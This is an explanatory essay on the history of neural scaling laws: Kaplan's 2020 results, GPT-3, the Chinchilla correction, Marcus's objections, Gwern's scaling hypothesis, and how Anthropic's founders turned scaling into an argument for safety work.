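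The argument that language models violate the Bitter Lesson depends on a stricter standard, that a system should get its data from its own actions, and on a prediction that systems meeting this standard will outperform language models. Language models have moved towards that standard as reinforcement learning has become a larger part of their training, and by Sutton's account some can already make discoveries. No system trained from experience alone has matched them at language or programming. Until one does, the prediction is unconfirmed, and the evidence so far favours Amodei's view that a language model can be the starting point for learning from experience.

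## The scaling laws that Anthropic's future founders measured at OpenAI

In January 2020, ten months after *The Bitter Lesson*, Jared Kaplan and colleagues published a formula for how much language models improve with extra compute. Neither Dario Amodei's memo nor Sutton's essay had included one. Kaplan, Amodei, Sam McCandlish and Tom Brown, four of the paper's ten authors, later co-founded Anthropic. Kaplan and McCandlish led the research, and Amodei advised them throughout.

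Kaplan was an academic theoretical physicist for the first 15 years of his career, according to the Hertz Foundation. In *Scaling and the Road to Human-Level AI* (Kaplan, 2025), a talk to young founders, he said the work began with "the dumbest possible question". People in the 2010s kept saying that big data was important, so he wanted to know how big it should be and how much it helped. When AI researchers told him that learning converged exponentially, he asked whether they were sure it wasn't a power law.

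Physicists have some reason to expect simple answers to such questions. Nobody can track the more than 10^22 molecules in a litre of air, but a one-line formula relates the air's pressure to its temperature and volume because the irregularities average out. Kaplan made this comparison in Nature and Science Podcast's *Looking Back at AI Scaling with Anthropic Co-Founder Jared Kaplan* (2023), suggesting that networks and datasets are so large that a kind of law of large numbers applies to them. He and his co-authors had already compared their formulas to the ideal gas law. Physicists can derive that law from the motion of molecules, but the OpenAI team had no derivation for its formulas. They listed this as their first caveat, and added that without a theory it was hard to know when to trust the formulas. Kaplan recalled that the precision "really blew us away", so he seems to have expected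 a trend but not such a tidy one.

### What the team varied

Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers on about 16 billion words from an expanded version of GPT-2's training set, a collection of web pages linked from Reddit. The smallest model had 768 parameters, fewer than a fifth as many as Karpathy's, and the largest had 1.5 billion. These counts exclude the parameters that turn each token into a list of numbers, because the trends were much cleaner without them. The team varied the amount of training data from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. They also varied the depth and width of the networks, the length of text a model could process at once, and the number of examples in each training step.

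| What limits the model | Exponent | Ten times as much multiplies the loss by | Increase needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.076 | 0.84 | About 9,000-fold |
| Training data | 0.095 | 0.80 | About 1,500-fold |
| Compute, spent in the best way | 0.050 | 0.89 | About 1,000,000-fold |

Each exponent applies only while the other quantities are plentiful. The evidence for the exponents is also uneven, since the compute trend covered eight orders of magnitude and the data trend only about two. Hestness and colleagues had found a slower improvement with data, but they used recurrent networks that predicted whole words, so the two results are hard to compare.

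The shape of the network had little effect on its loss. After adjusting for a small difference in size, the team found that a wide network with six layers came within 3 per cent of the loss of a narrow one with 48. This supports Amodei's view that clever design matters less than scale, though only among transformers. The team also trained LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, which predicted the early part of a passage as well as transformers did but the later part less well. This fits Amodei's complaint that recurrent networks lose information from the distant past.

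The researchers then tested models on books, Wikipedia and other web text that was not in the training data. The loss was somewhat higher than on the Reddit-linked pages, but it fell in parallel as the models grew. Amodei remembered that GPT-1's progress on fiction, by contrast, did little to improve its performance on other kinds of writing. A plausible reason for the difference is that the newer models trained on a wide range of text.

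### Why steady gains need exponentially growing compute

For compute, the team's formula is

L = (C_c / C)^0.050

where C is the compute in petaflop/s-days and C_c is 310 million of the same units. One petaflop/s-day is a thousand million million operations a second for a day, or about 8.6 × 10^19 operations. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, which is about 0.89.

| Compute, petaflop/s-days | Loss per token from the formula | As uncertain as a blind guess among |
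|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.66 | 14 tokens |
| 10 | 2.37 | 11 tokens |
| 100 | 2.11 | 8 tokens |
| 1,000 | 1.88 | 7 tokens |
| 10,000 | 1.68 | 5 tokens |

The rows from 100 upwards go beyond anything the team had trained.

Each row uses ten times as much compute as the one before and lowers the loss by the same 11 per cent. A laboratory that adds a fixed number of chips each year will therefore see its progress slow. To keep improving at a steady rate, it has to multiply its compute by the same factor each year. If it doubles its compute annually, each 11 per cent reduction takes a little over three years. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that power laws mean "diminishing returns with increasing scale".

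A fall of 11 per cent may be worth more than it sounds, because the loss has a floor above zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, includes this floor in the scaling law:

L = L_∞ + A C^−α

Here L_∞ is the floor, and A and α are constants. Only the part of the loss above the floor can shrink. If the floor were 1.5, lowering the loss from 1.88 to 1.68 would remove more than half of that part. Researchers do not know the floor with any confidence, so it is hard for them to tell how much learning a given drop in loss represents.

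The OpenAI team also worked out from its measurements how best to use a given amount of compute. For ten times the compute, it recommended a model about five times larger and only about twice the data, writing that "big models may be more important than big data." It also recommended stopping training while the loss was still about 10 per cent above the level it would eventually reach, because larger models learn more from each example.

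This advice led to a contradiction. If data grows that slowly, the formula for compute eventually gives a lower loss than the formula for data allows. The two curves cross at roughly 10,000 petaflop/s-days, a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, though each figure could be wrong by a factor of ten. The team concluded that its laws must fail by that point, and guessed that models might by then have learned all the reliable information in text.

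### GPT-3 as the large test

Four months later, OpenAI tested the prediction with a model more than a hundred times larger. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) credits Kaplan and McCandlish with first predicting that a giant language model would keep improving, Amodei with designing and leading the research, and Sutskever with advocating early on for scaling such models. The four future Anthropic founders who co-wrote the first paper also co-wrote this one, as did two more, Benjamin Mann and Jack Clark.

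The team trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens each. Only the largest is usually called GPT-3. Training it took 3,640 petaflop/s-days of compute, which was within the margin of error of the point where the scaling laws were expected to fail. The loss still followed the earlier power law for another two orders of magnitude of compute, with at most a slight bend.

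Brown and colleagues studied how the lower loss affected what a model could do. Until then, developers usually had to train a language model further on thousands of examples to make it do a particular task. With GPT-3, they used few-shot learning, which left the model's parameters fixed. They put between 10 and 100 solved examples in the model's input, followed by a new problem, and had it predict what came next. For example, the input might contain several ungrammatical sentences with corrections, then one without a correction.

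On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 got 64 per cent right with no examples and 71 per cent with several. The second score beat the best systems trained specifically for the task that, like GPT-3, had to answer without looking anything up. On analogy questions from the American college entrance exam, GPT-3 scored 65 per cent, against an average of 57 per cent for applicants.

LAMBADA, a benchmark in which models predict the last word of a passage, tested scaling more directly. Other researchers had noted that a recent doubling of model size raised the score by only 1.5 percentage points, and had argued that adding orders of magnitude of hardware and data was "not the path forward". GPT-3 beat the previous record by 8 points without examples and by 18 with them, partly because the examples made clear that the answer had to be exactly one word.

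Arithmetic improved much less smoothly. GPT-3 added two-digit numbers perfectly and got 80 per cent of three-digit additions right. The next-largest model, with 13 billion parameters, got only half of the two-digit sums right and fewer than a tenth of the harder problems. Memorisation is an unlikely explanation. When the team searched the training data for 2,000 of the three-digit additions, it found 17, and GPT-3's wrong answers often came from forgetting to carry a 1. Nobody could have predicted this jump from the loss curve. Kaplan and colleagues had warned in January that smooth improvement in loss might hide sudden changes in ability, just as smooth economic growth does not reveal the inventions behind it.

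GPT-3 failed almost completely at some tasks. It did no better than chance at judging whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, and it could almost never work out a word that had been spelled backwards. It scored 72 on SuperGLUE, a collection of language tests, while the best specially trained system scored 89. The researchers also admitted that a bug had left some test material in the training data, although removing the affected questions changed most scores very little.

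"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the GPT-3 paper, argues that scaling up pure prediction is "likely to hit limits", because it gives every token equal weight and because a useful assistant has to pursue goals. It suggests adding reinforcement learning, human judgements and images. This is consistent with Amodei's insistence on the right objective, but it is well short of the claim that prediction and size are enough. Gwern drew a much bolder conclusion from the same results.

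### The correction from Chinchilla

Other laboratories followed the 2020 advice on how to allocate compute. DeepMind trained Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. MT-NLG had 530 billion parameters and was trained on even less data. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022), also from DeepMind, tested the advice by training more than 400 models and found that it was wrong.

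"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" used three methods to find the best model size for a given amount of compute. The simplest was to fix nine compute budgets and train models of many sizes on each, with larger models getting fewer tokens. For every budget, the final loss was lowest at an intermediate size, because smaller models couldn't learn as much and larger ones saw too little text. When the budget grew tenfold, the best model size and the amount of training data each grew about threefold. The other two methods gave nearly the same answer. Kaplan and colleagues had instead recommended using most of any increase in compute to make the model larger.

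The disagreement arose mainly from how the OpenAI team estimated the results of short training runs. Researchers usually reduce the size of the training steps as a run goes on, and the loss falls noticeably as the steps get small. The OpenAI team had used one schedule for all its models, set for about 130 billion tokens, and had estimated the results of shorter runs from the loss partway through. Those losses were too high because the steps had not shrunk yet. At small budgets, where runs are short, this error made it look better to train a smaller model for longer. It had little effect at large budgets, so the best model size seemed to start too low and rise too steeply as the budget grew. Hoffmann and colleagues also used larger models, which matters because the trend bends slightly, and many of the 2020 models had fewer than 100 million parameters.

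To test their result, they trained a 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, with the same compute as Gopher.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| BIG-bench, 62 varied tasks | 54.4% | 65.1% |
| LAMBADA | 74.5% | 77.4% |

Chinchilla also beat GPT-3 and MT-NLG on most tests, and it took much less computation to run than Gopher because it was a quarter of the size. Its MMLU score was higher than professional-level forecasters had expected of the best model in June 2023, which was still more than a year away. The comparison with Gopher was not perfectly controlled, because DeepMind had also changed the mixture of training text and the method for updating the parameters, and it had only these two runs at full size. Still, such small changes are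 unlikely to make up for losing three-quarters of the parameters.

GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter, compared with 20 for Chinchilla. At Chinchilla's ratio, the compute used for GPT-3 would have trained a model of about 51 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. GPT-3's actual size would have been the best choice only with around 4 trillion training tokens and more than twelve times the compute.

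The correction overturned the advice to favour model size over data. It also removed the reasoning behind the predicted breakdown, which depended on data growing slowly. The mistake went unnoticed for two years, even though GPT-3's loss landed close to the predicted line. A laboratory that trains only oversized models can get a very regular curve without finding out that a better one exists.

What survived was the regular relation between compute and loss. Hoffmann and colleagues still assumed a power law, still found that stopping before the lowest possible loss was efficient, and wrote the loss as

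L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants. E is the floor set by the unpredictability of text. The next term is the penalty for a model that is too small, and the last is the penalty for too little training. A laboratory that keeps enlarging the model while leaving the data alone shrinks one penalty and is stuck with the other.

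*On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports that this formula often fits worse than other methods and has no theoretical basis. Developers have also moved away from the ratio of 20, which gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget but ignores the cost of using the model afterwards. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that many developers deliberately train small models on far more text than this ratio prescribes, because smaller models are cheaper to run.

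Chinchilla showed that developers could train better models with the same compute, but they would need much more text. DeepMind estimated that a trillion-parameter model would need 21 trillion tokens. This made Sutskever's later warning about the finite supply of internet data much more pressing than it would have been under the 2020 rule.

### Gary Marcus's objection

In March 2022, the month of the Chinchilla paper, Gary Marcus published an essay, "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". In Fortune (2025), he traced much of the enthusiasm for scaling to the 2020 paper and quoted his essay's warning that there were "serious holes in the scaling argument". One was that the measures that had improved with scale didn't capture what he thought mattered most, whether a model understood anything. Another, as he has since put it, was that scaling laws are only empirical generalisations, not laws of physics.

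He is right that nothing guarantees the curves will continue, as Kaplan and colleagues admitted in their caveats. In his 2025 talk, Kaplan replied that a trend which holds over many orders of magnitude will probably hold for a good deal longer. This is a sensible assumption for the next factor of ten or a hundred, but it gets weaker the further anyone extends it. When the interviewer asked what would convince him that the curve was changing, Kaplan said it would take a lot, because whenever scaling had looked broken over the previous five years, the cause had turned out to be a mistake in training. His experience is some evidence for his view, since a laboratory can fix the mistake and see whether the loss returns to the line. But it also gives him an explanation for any failure, much as Sutskever's slogan does.

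Researchers have made some progress in explaining why the scaling laws exist. The physicists Alexander Maloney, Daniel Roberts and James Sully have proposed one explanation, which is described by IAIFI, an American institute for physics and AI. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* tests whether power laws in the data are necessary. Language has many of these, such as the relation between a word's frequency and its rank. Its experiment used a random network of 8,000 points and 50,000 links, with no power laws in it, and trained small transformers to predict random walks along the links. The loss still followed power laws in model size and data. Whatever causes them is therefore not peculiar to human language, which makes it less likely that the 2020 result was an accident of one dataset, though the experiment doesn't show where the curves end.

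The scaling trends have continued so far. *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) trained ordinary language models as a baseline and again found approximate power laws in compute, and OpenAI's own record showed its pretraining loss still improving in November 2026. Marcus told Communications of the ACM that people had dismissed his talk of diminishing returns by pointing to the scaling laws. That was a poor reply, because the laws themselves describe diminishing returns. The dispute should have been about whether returns would fall faster than the power law, and there is little sign that they have for loss.

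The link between loss and reasoning is harder to defend in general. Marcus, in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, pointed to a benchmark paper with 442 authors in which some abilities improved with scale and others did not. GPT-3's results were similarly uneven. Chinchilla had a lower loss than Gopher but produced toxic text about as often. Yet a low score at one scale is weak evidence about the next, because abilities that seem to have stalled can start to improve. Earlier work had suggested that larger models were no better at avoiding common falsehoods, but Chinchilla then scored 44 per cent on a test of this, compared with Gopher's 30.

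Kaplan answered with evidence that does not rely on loss. He described an experiment by Andy Jones, a researcher working alone with perhaps a single graphics chip, who used different amounts of compute to train programs to play the board game Hex. Jones rated the programs with the system used in chess, and their ratings rose along nearly straight lines as compute increased. The ratings measure skill rather than prediction error, though only in a small game with exact rules. Kaplan also cited a 2025 finding by the evaluator METR that the length of tasks AI models could complete was doubling about every seven months.

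An audience member asked Kaplan how slow, regular reductions in loss could produce exponential growth in the length of tasks that models can complete. Kaplan said he didn't know, but suggested that long tasks depend on noticing and correcting mistakes. A model with a 2 per cent chance of an unrecoverable error at each step has an even chance of completing about 34 steps. Cutting that error rate to 1 per cent raises the number to about 69, so a small gain in reliability doubles the length of the task. This shows how the two trends could fit together, but no one has a formula for calculating task length from loss.

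The stronger forms of Marcus's objection have become difficult to maintain. The claim that deep learning was hitting a wall in 2022 is hard to reconcile with the growth in task length that METR measured, or with Amodei's remark to Patel in early 2026 that some of Anthropic's engineers no longer wrote any code. In *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*, Marcus had already conceded that scaling "undeniably helped". But he was disputing the idea that more data and compute for existing language models would be enough for general intelligence, and success at programming does not show that. By 2026 the leading models had gone through a great deal of reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, one of the additions that Brown and colleagues had said would probably be necessary.

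## Gwern's 2020 essays on GPT-3 and scaling

Many researchers found GPT-3 disappointing because it was more than a hundred times larger than GPT-2 but improved only moderately on standard tests. Two years later, in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Gwern Branwen cited "GPT-3: A Disappointing Paper" as the consensus in 2020. He had thought the opposite, and wrote *The Scaling Hypothesis* in response. In his *Dwarkesh Patel Interview* in August 2024, he recalled that the comments on Twitter had made him so angry that he had to write down why they were wrong.

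Gwern is an independent writer who publishes under a pseudonym on his own website. He learned to write long articles by editing Wikipedia, and for years he lived on about $12,000 a year. GPT-3 surprised him too. He had expected the gains from scaling to fade by about 100 billion parameters, based on results from other companies' models of up to 17 billion.

Gwern thought the standard tests missed most of what was new about GPT-3. In a companion collection, "GPT-3 Creative Writing", he published poems and humour by the model, and he urged people to read samples before judging it from graphs. He also blamed some of its poor scores on the way researchers had tested it. GPT-3 reads text in chunks of several characters, which makes long numbers hard for it to process, and adding commas to the numbers made it much better at five-digit addition. He concluded that samples can show that a model knows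 something but can't show that it doesn't. This is a fair warning about badly designed tests, but anyone who explains every failure this way will never find evidence against a model.

### The strong hypothesis and the blessings of scale

Gwern's strong scaling hypothesis is that once researchers find an architecture that scales and works for almost anything, such as the transformer, a more powerful network is just a larger version of a weak one. He compared this to the human brain, which looks much like an enlarged primate brain and, he thought, uses similar circuits for different jobs.

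Under the weak hypothesis, researchers still have to invent separate modules for abilities such as long-term memory and exploration, but they can scale up each module once it exists. A laboratory that built a machine as intelligent as a rat would therefore have done most of the work, because a human-level machine would use the same modules at a larger scale.

As evidence for the strong version, he cited what he called the "blessings of scale". In deep learning, he wrote, "hard problems are easier to solve than easy problems", because large networks with varied data learn faster and more reliably. In the video game CoinRun, for example, programs trained on a few hundred levels learned those levels one by one and got worse at others, while programs trained on thousands began to succeed at levels they had never seen.

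He explained this by treating a large network as a collection of many small models that compete to predict the data. He wrote that "neural nets are lazy", so the first models to succeed are those that memorise answers or rely on superficial clues. To do addition, for example, a network could store tens of thousands of sums in the space it would need for a general method, so memorising takes less space at first. But there are 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers to add, and 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers. The table of answers keeps growing while the method stays the same size, so with enough examples the network should learn the method.

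Gwern presented this conjecture as one of several ideas that might explain the pattern. Like Sutton, he drew most of his examples from successes.

### Why the last reductions in loss should matter most

Gwern's central argument is about what a model must learn to keep improving its predictions. He measured loss in bits per character. Predicting a fair coin toss has a loss of one bit, and a model that has learned nothing, and so gives each of 256 possible characters equal probability, has a loss of eight bits.

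| Loss, bits per character | What the model has learned |
|---|---|
| 8 | Nothing |
| About 5 | How often each letter and the space occur |
| 3 to 4 | Spelling and punctuation |
| Below 3 | Which words tend to appear near each other |
| About 2 | Enough grammar for sentences that mean something |
| 1 to 2 | Enough to sound human for a few sentences |
| About 0.7 | What a person knows |

These figures are illustrative. Gwern based the stages on his experience with small networks that read one character at a time. The human figure comes from experiments in which people guess the next letter. It is near the bottom of the 0.6-to-1.3-bit range that Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated in 1951.

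One of Gwern's examples is the sentence "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream". Suppose a model is predicting the word after "because" and has narrowed it down to "he" or "she". If it hasn't learned to connect names with gender, it gives each a probability of one half, so its loss on the correct word is −log₂ 0.5, or 1 bit. A model that has learned the connection might give "she" a probability of 99 per cent, for a loss of 0.014 bits. Averaged over the sentence's 73 characters, the improvement is less than 0.014 bits per character. Any reader would notice the wrong pronoun, but at 2 bits per character the loss on the whole sentence is 146 bits, and getting the pronoun right reduces that by less than one per cent.

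More serious mistakes have even less effect on the average. A model may write that a man is alive and ten sentences later that he is dead, or that ice cream will melt in a freezer. If avoiding such a mistake saves one bit in every 10,000 characters, the loss falls by 0.0001 bits per character. Once the model has learned the easy patterns, only facts, reasoning and an understanding of people's motives can improve its predictions further. Gwern concluded that "nothing less than true understanding will suffice for ideal prediction". He compared these last bits to the decisions in a person's life, where one bad choice among millions can lead to prison.

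The last bits of loss also take the most compute to remove, as Gwern said and the scaling laws quantify. Scaling is worthwhile only if the value of each further reduction rises fast enough to justify the extra compute, and nobody had a formula for that value. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* accepts that scaling has worked very well but points out that the graphs look so steady because they use logarithmic scales, which hide how much compute each further gain takes.

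Gwern didn't dispute this. In a comment on Econlib's *The importance of diminishing returns* (2024), he replied that the severe diminishing returns were already well known and that researchers had measured them. In *Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'*, he proposed reserving the term "diminishing returns" for results worse than the known power laws predict. That would make the debate clearer, but a lab whose results matched those predictions could still find the next step too expensive for what it gains.

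### Learning a task from a few examples

Gwern was most impressed that GPT-3 could pick up a new task from examples in its input. He called this meta-learning, or learning to learn. GPT-2 had learned some common tasks, such as summarising, but GPT-3 seemed to have learned how to work out what a task was, which nobody had designed it to do.

His explanation follows from the argument about loss. Text from the internet contains a huge number of small tasks in slightly different forms, and most are too rare for a model to learn separately. A model that can infer a pattern from the preceding lines will better predict the text in all of these tasks. Matthew Botvinick, a DeepMind researcher, had seen something similar when he used reinforcement learning to train networks with memory on series of related tasks. Meta-learning appeared whichever architecture he used, and he described it as "something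 that just happens".

GPT-3's results give this claim some support, but the examples may teach the model something or may only show it what the tester wants, as they did in the LAMBADA test. A benchmark score doesn't separate these two effects.

### A small bet that the larger laboratories had not made

Critics of GPT-3 also complained about its cost, which Gwern put at about $5 million and considered tiny. Particle physicists were asking for $24 billion for a new collider at the time, enough to train GPT-3 almost 5,000 times. He estimated that models with trillions of parameters would cost between $10 million and $100 million without any improvement in efficiency. Generating a hundred pages of output with GPT-3 used only a few cents' worth of electricity.

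He called the gap between the computing power available and the amount researchers used for AI a "hardware overhang". To show how a shortage of compute had held back earlier work, he quoted Peter Norvig, a co-author of the standard AI textbook, who had tried neural networks as a graduate student in about 1981. Norvig and his fellow students ran one on its first real problem overnight and for another day, saw no result and went back to coding knowledge by hand. Gwern estimated that a 2020 graphics chip could do the same amount of calculation in under a millisecond.

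Gwern thought Google's laboratories had the money, hardware and people to run such a cheap experiment first, but did not believe in scaling as Sutskever and Amodei did. In his view, Google Brain wanted results it could soon use in products such as Google Translate. DeepMind held the weak hypothesis, took much of its inspiration from neuroscience, and had secure funding, so it had no reason to gamble. OpenAI had less money and fewer people, and could not have beaten DeepMind by DeepMind's own methods, so it had little to lose by betting on scale. It set up a for-profit company to pay for the computers. Sutskever had given much the same explanation for why neural networks took so long to succeed. He said that the ideas existed, and that once researchers had data and compute, they still lacked "conviction".

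Gwern inferred these laboratories' beliefs from what they published and how researchers talked online. Events supported him at first, since five months after GPT-3 appeared, no other comparable model had more than 17 billion parameters. He also thought that DeepMind might spend another decade or two assembling its modules, and that GPT-3 was unlikely to start an arms race. But by the spring of 2022 DeepMind had trained Gopher and Chinchilla, and *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* describes both Google laboratories as prioritizing scaling. He may have been right about what they believed in 2020, but he greatly underestimated how quickly they would change their minds.

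He made a similar mistake in the 2022 essay, predicting that the largest companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to let the public use their models directly. OpenAI released ChatGPT later that year, and its success pushed Google to merge its two laboratories. Gwern later added a note calling this his most important wrong prediction.

### Who influenced Gwern, and whether he influenced Anthropic

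In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern credited a few "diehard connectionists", people who expected intelligence to come from large networks of simple units. He named Moravec, Sutskever, Legg, Amodei and Jürgen Schmidhuber, another early neural network researcher. Sutton is not on that list, although Gwern used the phrase "Bitter Lesson" several times for much the same idea.

Moravec was Branwen's earliest influence. Branwen told Patel that when he read Moravec and Kurzweil in the mid-2000s, he thought it was "magical thinking" to expect the right algorithm to appear just because a big enough computer existed. Legg's blog posts, which updated Moravec's and Kurzweil's forecasts, kept the idea in his mind. After AlexNet in 2012, he noticed that datasets and models kept growing and that people kept finding new uses for neural networks. He came to see GPT-3 as the crucial test because, if scaling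 didn't work, such a large increase in size should have produced an unimpressive model. In *30 Questions for Hans Moravec* (2026), Branwen asked why Moravec had been silent for almost two decades despite his "vindication".

Sutskever and Amodei influenced Gwern more directly, through the results he was interpreting. Amodei, Kaplan and McCandlish were all still at OpenAI when the essay appeared, and they already believed in scaling strongly enough to have produced those results, so the essay cannot have given Anthropic's founders the idea. This fits Goedecke's description of Gwern, in *Overtraining as the path to human-like AI*, as the earliest person outside OpenAI to anticipate the potential of large language models.

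The essay might still have encouraged them later, but the evidence for this is thin. Patel introduced Gwern as someone who had "deeply influenced the people building AGI" but named none of them. In an exchange from about 2024, quoted in the online discussion *scaling hypothesis 2 are humans just more over parameterized*, someone asked Gwern about a rumour that he sometimes shared ideas with Anthropic. He replied that the company was "in little need of ideas from me" but that he would probably pause such things for a while. This suggests he had some contact with the company years after it was founded, but it does not show that its leaders drew on the essay. Amodei traces his belief in scaling to his work at Baidu and to Sutskever. The clearest later influence was Anthropic's on Gwern, who in August 2024 was using what he called "the Anthropic timeline of 2028" to plan his own work.

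### Whether a low loss requires understanding

Before GPT-3, the argument from prediction seemed to Gwern like a magic trick. Mathematicians can describe procedures that would solve any problem on a computer larger than the universe, and he suspected that learning to reason by predicting text might be equally impractical. It could take more text than exists, or a model could use up its capacity memorising facts and never learn to reason. The argument shows what a perfect predictor must know, but not that training will produce one. GPT-3's performance persuaded him that training could at least make a lot of progress towards one.

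Gwern even suggested that older recurrent networks would probably have worked too, with more compute. There is some reason to doubt this, because LSTMs are weak on the later parts of a passage, and a model that learns a task from examples in its prompt has to make good use of the earlier text.

One critique, *larger language models may disappoint you*, accepted the premise about loss in *The Scaling Hypothesis*. It predicted that larger models would get better at producing text that sounds like abstract reasoning, but that "little will come of it". This prediction is hard to reconcile with the amount of programming that models now do. That programming doesn't prove Gwern right about prediction, however, because reinforcement learning has since become a large part of training.

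Gwern made a significant error with units when comparing models with people. He wrote that GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's loss per token, from about 3.3 to 1.73. The first figure is in bits, but the second came from OpenAI's formula, which uses natural logarithms. In natural-log units, GPT-2's loss was about 2.3, so the reduction was closer to a quarter.

He also guessed from a few patchy benchmarks that GPT-3's prediction error was about twice a person's. In an extrapolation he called irresponsible, he extended the curve to half of 1.73 and calculated that a model would need 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute to match human prediction. That much compute would have cost about $10 trillion in 2020. If the compute used in the largest training runs kept doubling every 3.4 months, they would reach that amount in 2027.

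GPT-3's loss was 1.73 nats per token, or 2.5 bits. A token of English averages about four characters, so GPT-3 was at roughly 0.6 bits per character, compared with Gwern's figure of 0.7 for people. The texts were different, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that GPT-3 may already have matched people at predicting text on average, even though it was plainly worse at reasoning.

Gwern later reached a similar view in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*. He wrote that even GPT-2 seemed superhuman at predicting the next token, although it did far worse than people at most other things, and suggested that people predict the important tokens better. This fits the Janelle example, because a model can make up for many wrong pronouns by being slightly better than a person at names, dates and stock phrases.

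Gwern's 2020 argument holds in its strictest form, which requires the model to predict every passage as well as a person could. Such a model would answer any written question as well as the person. But laboratories measure average prediction error over ordinary text, and a low average doesn't guarantee good predictions in the rare places where reasoning matters.

### Gwern's later doubts about how models learn

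In his essay on catapulting, which he began in April 2024, Gwern still calls the scaling view "broadly correct". His main concern is that models memorise so much yet make simple mistakes no person would make. He now thinks that too much memorising keeps a network from finding the true method, because shortcuts already give it a low loss.

Part of his evidence is an effect called grokking. A small network trained on simple arithmetic soon gets every training example right but nearly every new one wrong. If training continues for long enough, the network sometimes starts getting the new ones right too, because it has replaced its memorized answers with a general method.

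This shows that two very different solutions can have the same training loss. It doesn't directly refute the 2020 argument, because the loss in the scaling laws is measured on text the model hasn't seen, where a table of memorised answers would fail. The greater danger is a shortcut that also works on most new text and fails only on unusual problems. Gwern thought language models had learned shortcuts of this kind for arithmetic. In 2020 he had expected a big enough model to learn addition itself, but in the later essay he wrote that even GPT-4 relied on a mixture of approximations, partial rules and memorised answers.

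He proposed training a network of more than 10 trillion parameters, perhaps 100 trillion, on only about 100 million words of very varied text. The size of the training steps would repeatedly rise and fall, and the large steps would knock the network out of solutions based on memorising. The network would look worse than an ordinary model for most of its training. He suggested testing the idea with little compute by training small models on only the hardest arithmetic problems and checking whether the method made the scaling curve steeper. Branwen (2024) rated his proposal "unlikely".

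In the online discussion of the essay, one commenter objected that, under the Chinchilla formula, even an infinitely large model would need about a tenth of the data to reach the same loss. The commenter estimated that people learn from a thousand to a million times less data than models do. Someone, apparently Gwern, replied in an unsigned comment that the formula describes one way of training and cannot rule out others, and cited experiments that had beaten it by repeating the data and penalising large parameters more heavily. The reply is right about the formula's limits, but a tenfold improvement would still leave most of the gap between models and people.

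Gwern also noticed a way for laboratories to get better data without changing how networks learn. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) quoted his comment on o1, an OpenAI model that works through problems at length before answering. Gwern thought much of o1's purpose was to produce training data for its successor. When o1 finds a correct answer, developers can cut out the dead ends and train the next model on what remains. This text contains far more reasoning than an ordinary web page, so the next model has less to gain from learning surface patterns.

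## How Anthropic made scaling a reason for safety work

The people who had measured scaling at OpenAI had to decide what to do if it continued. Jack Clark, who left OpenAI with Dario Amodei to co-found Anthropic, told Big Technology that Amodei "looked at this technology and assumed it would work". Clark thought anyone who assumes AI will become as smart as a person is bound to worry about safety.

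Amodei's interest in safety predated the scaling laws. In 2016, while at Google, he co-wrote a paper on how AI systems might misbehave, and moved to OpenAI that year to work on safety. The scaling results made the problem more urgent. During the GPT-3 project he had 50 to 60 per cent of OpenAI's compute, but he did not decide when the company released models or what it told the public. According to Clark, the group around Amodei spent half its time trying to convince colleagues of its views. Some at OpenAI thought Amodei was using safety to take control of the company. In December 2020 he left with Clark, his sister Daniela, the researcher Chris Olah and a handful of others.

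They planned to build leading language models, adopt safe practices that would pressure competitors to do the same, and publish what they learned, except for the core technical details. They numbered fewer than two dozen and would need billions of dollars, but Clark remembers feeling that much of it was inevitable: "We could see the path to the models getting good."

### The argument step by step

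Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explains the company's reasoning at length. The table lists the steps of that reasoning in order and adds a claim about Anthropic's effect on the industry, which Amodei later made explicit.

| Claim | Does it come from the scaling hypothesis? |
|---|---|
| More training compute makes AI more capable in general | Yes |
| Developers will keep increasing compute quickly | No, it depends on money and hardware |
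| AI may therefore soon match people at most intellectual work | It follows from the two claims above |
| Nobody knows how to make such a system behave well reliably | No |
| Researchers need large models to study the worst dangers and test the best remedies | Partly |
| They need to develop these models themselves | No |
| A careful company at the frontier prevents more harm than it causes by speeding up the field | No |
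| **Conclusion:** people who care about safety should build frontier models | |

The founders became more confident that models would keep getting more capable as some expected obstacles were overcome. In 2019 they had thought that logical reasoning, long-term memory and handling images as well as text might stop progress. By 2023 they thought reasoning and images were no longer barriers. They also noted that training a leading model still cost far less than the Hubble telescope, so there was plenty of room to spend more.

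The claim that a capable system will be hard to control does not follow from scaling, and Anthropic supported it with an analogy from chess. A novice can't spot a grandmaster's bad moves, though a grandmaster easily spots a novice's, and people supervising a system more competent than themselves would be in the novice's position. Anthropic also expected larger models to understand human values better and learn them more easily, so scale might also help with safety, although a model can understand those values without acting on them. The founders had worked on language models at OpenAI partly because it would be easier to experiment with how an AI engages with human values if it could read and write.

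Anthropic did not claim to know how hard it would be to make AI safe. If existing safety methods turned out to be nearly sufficient, its work would matter less. If success took a large scientific effort, its research might determine whether that effort succeeded. If safety proved impossible, its job would be to collect the evidence and persuade the world to stop. Anthropic said it should act as though this last case might be true until it had enough evidence against it.

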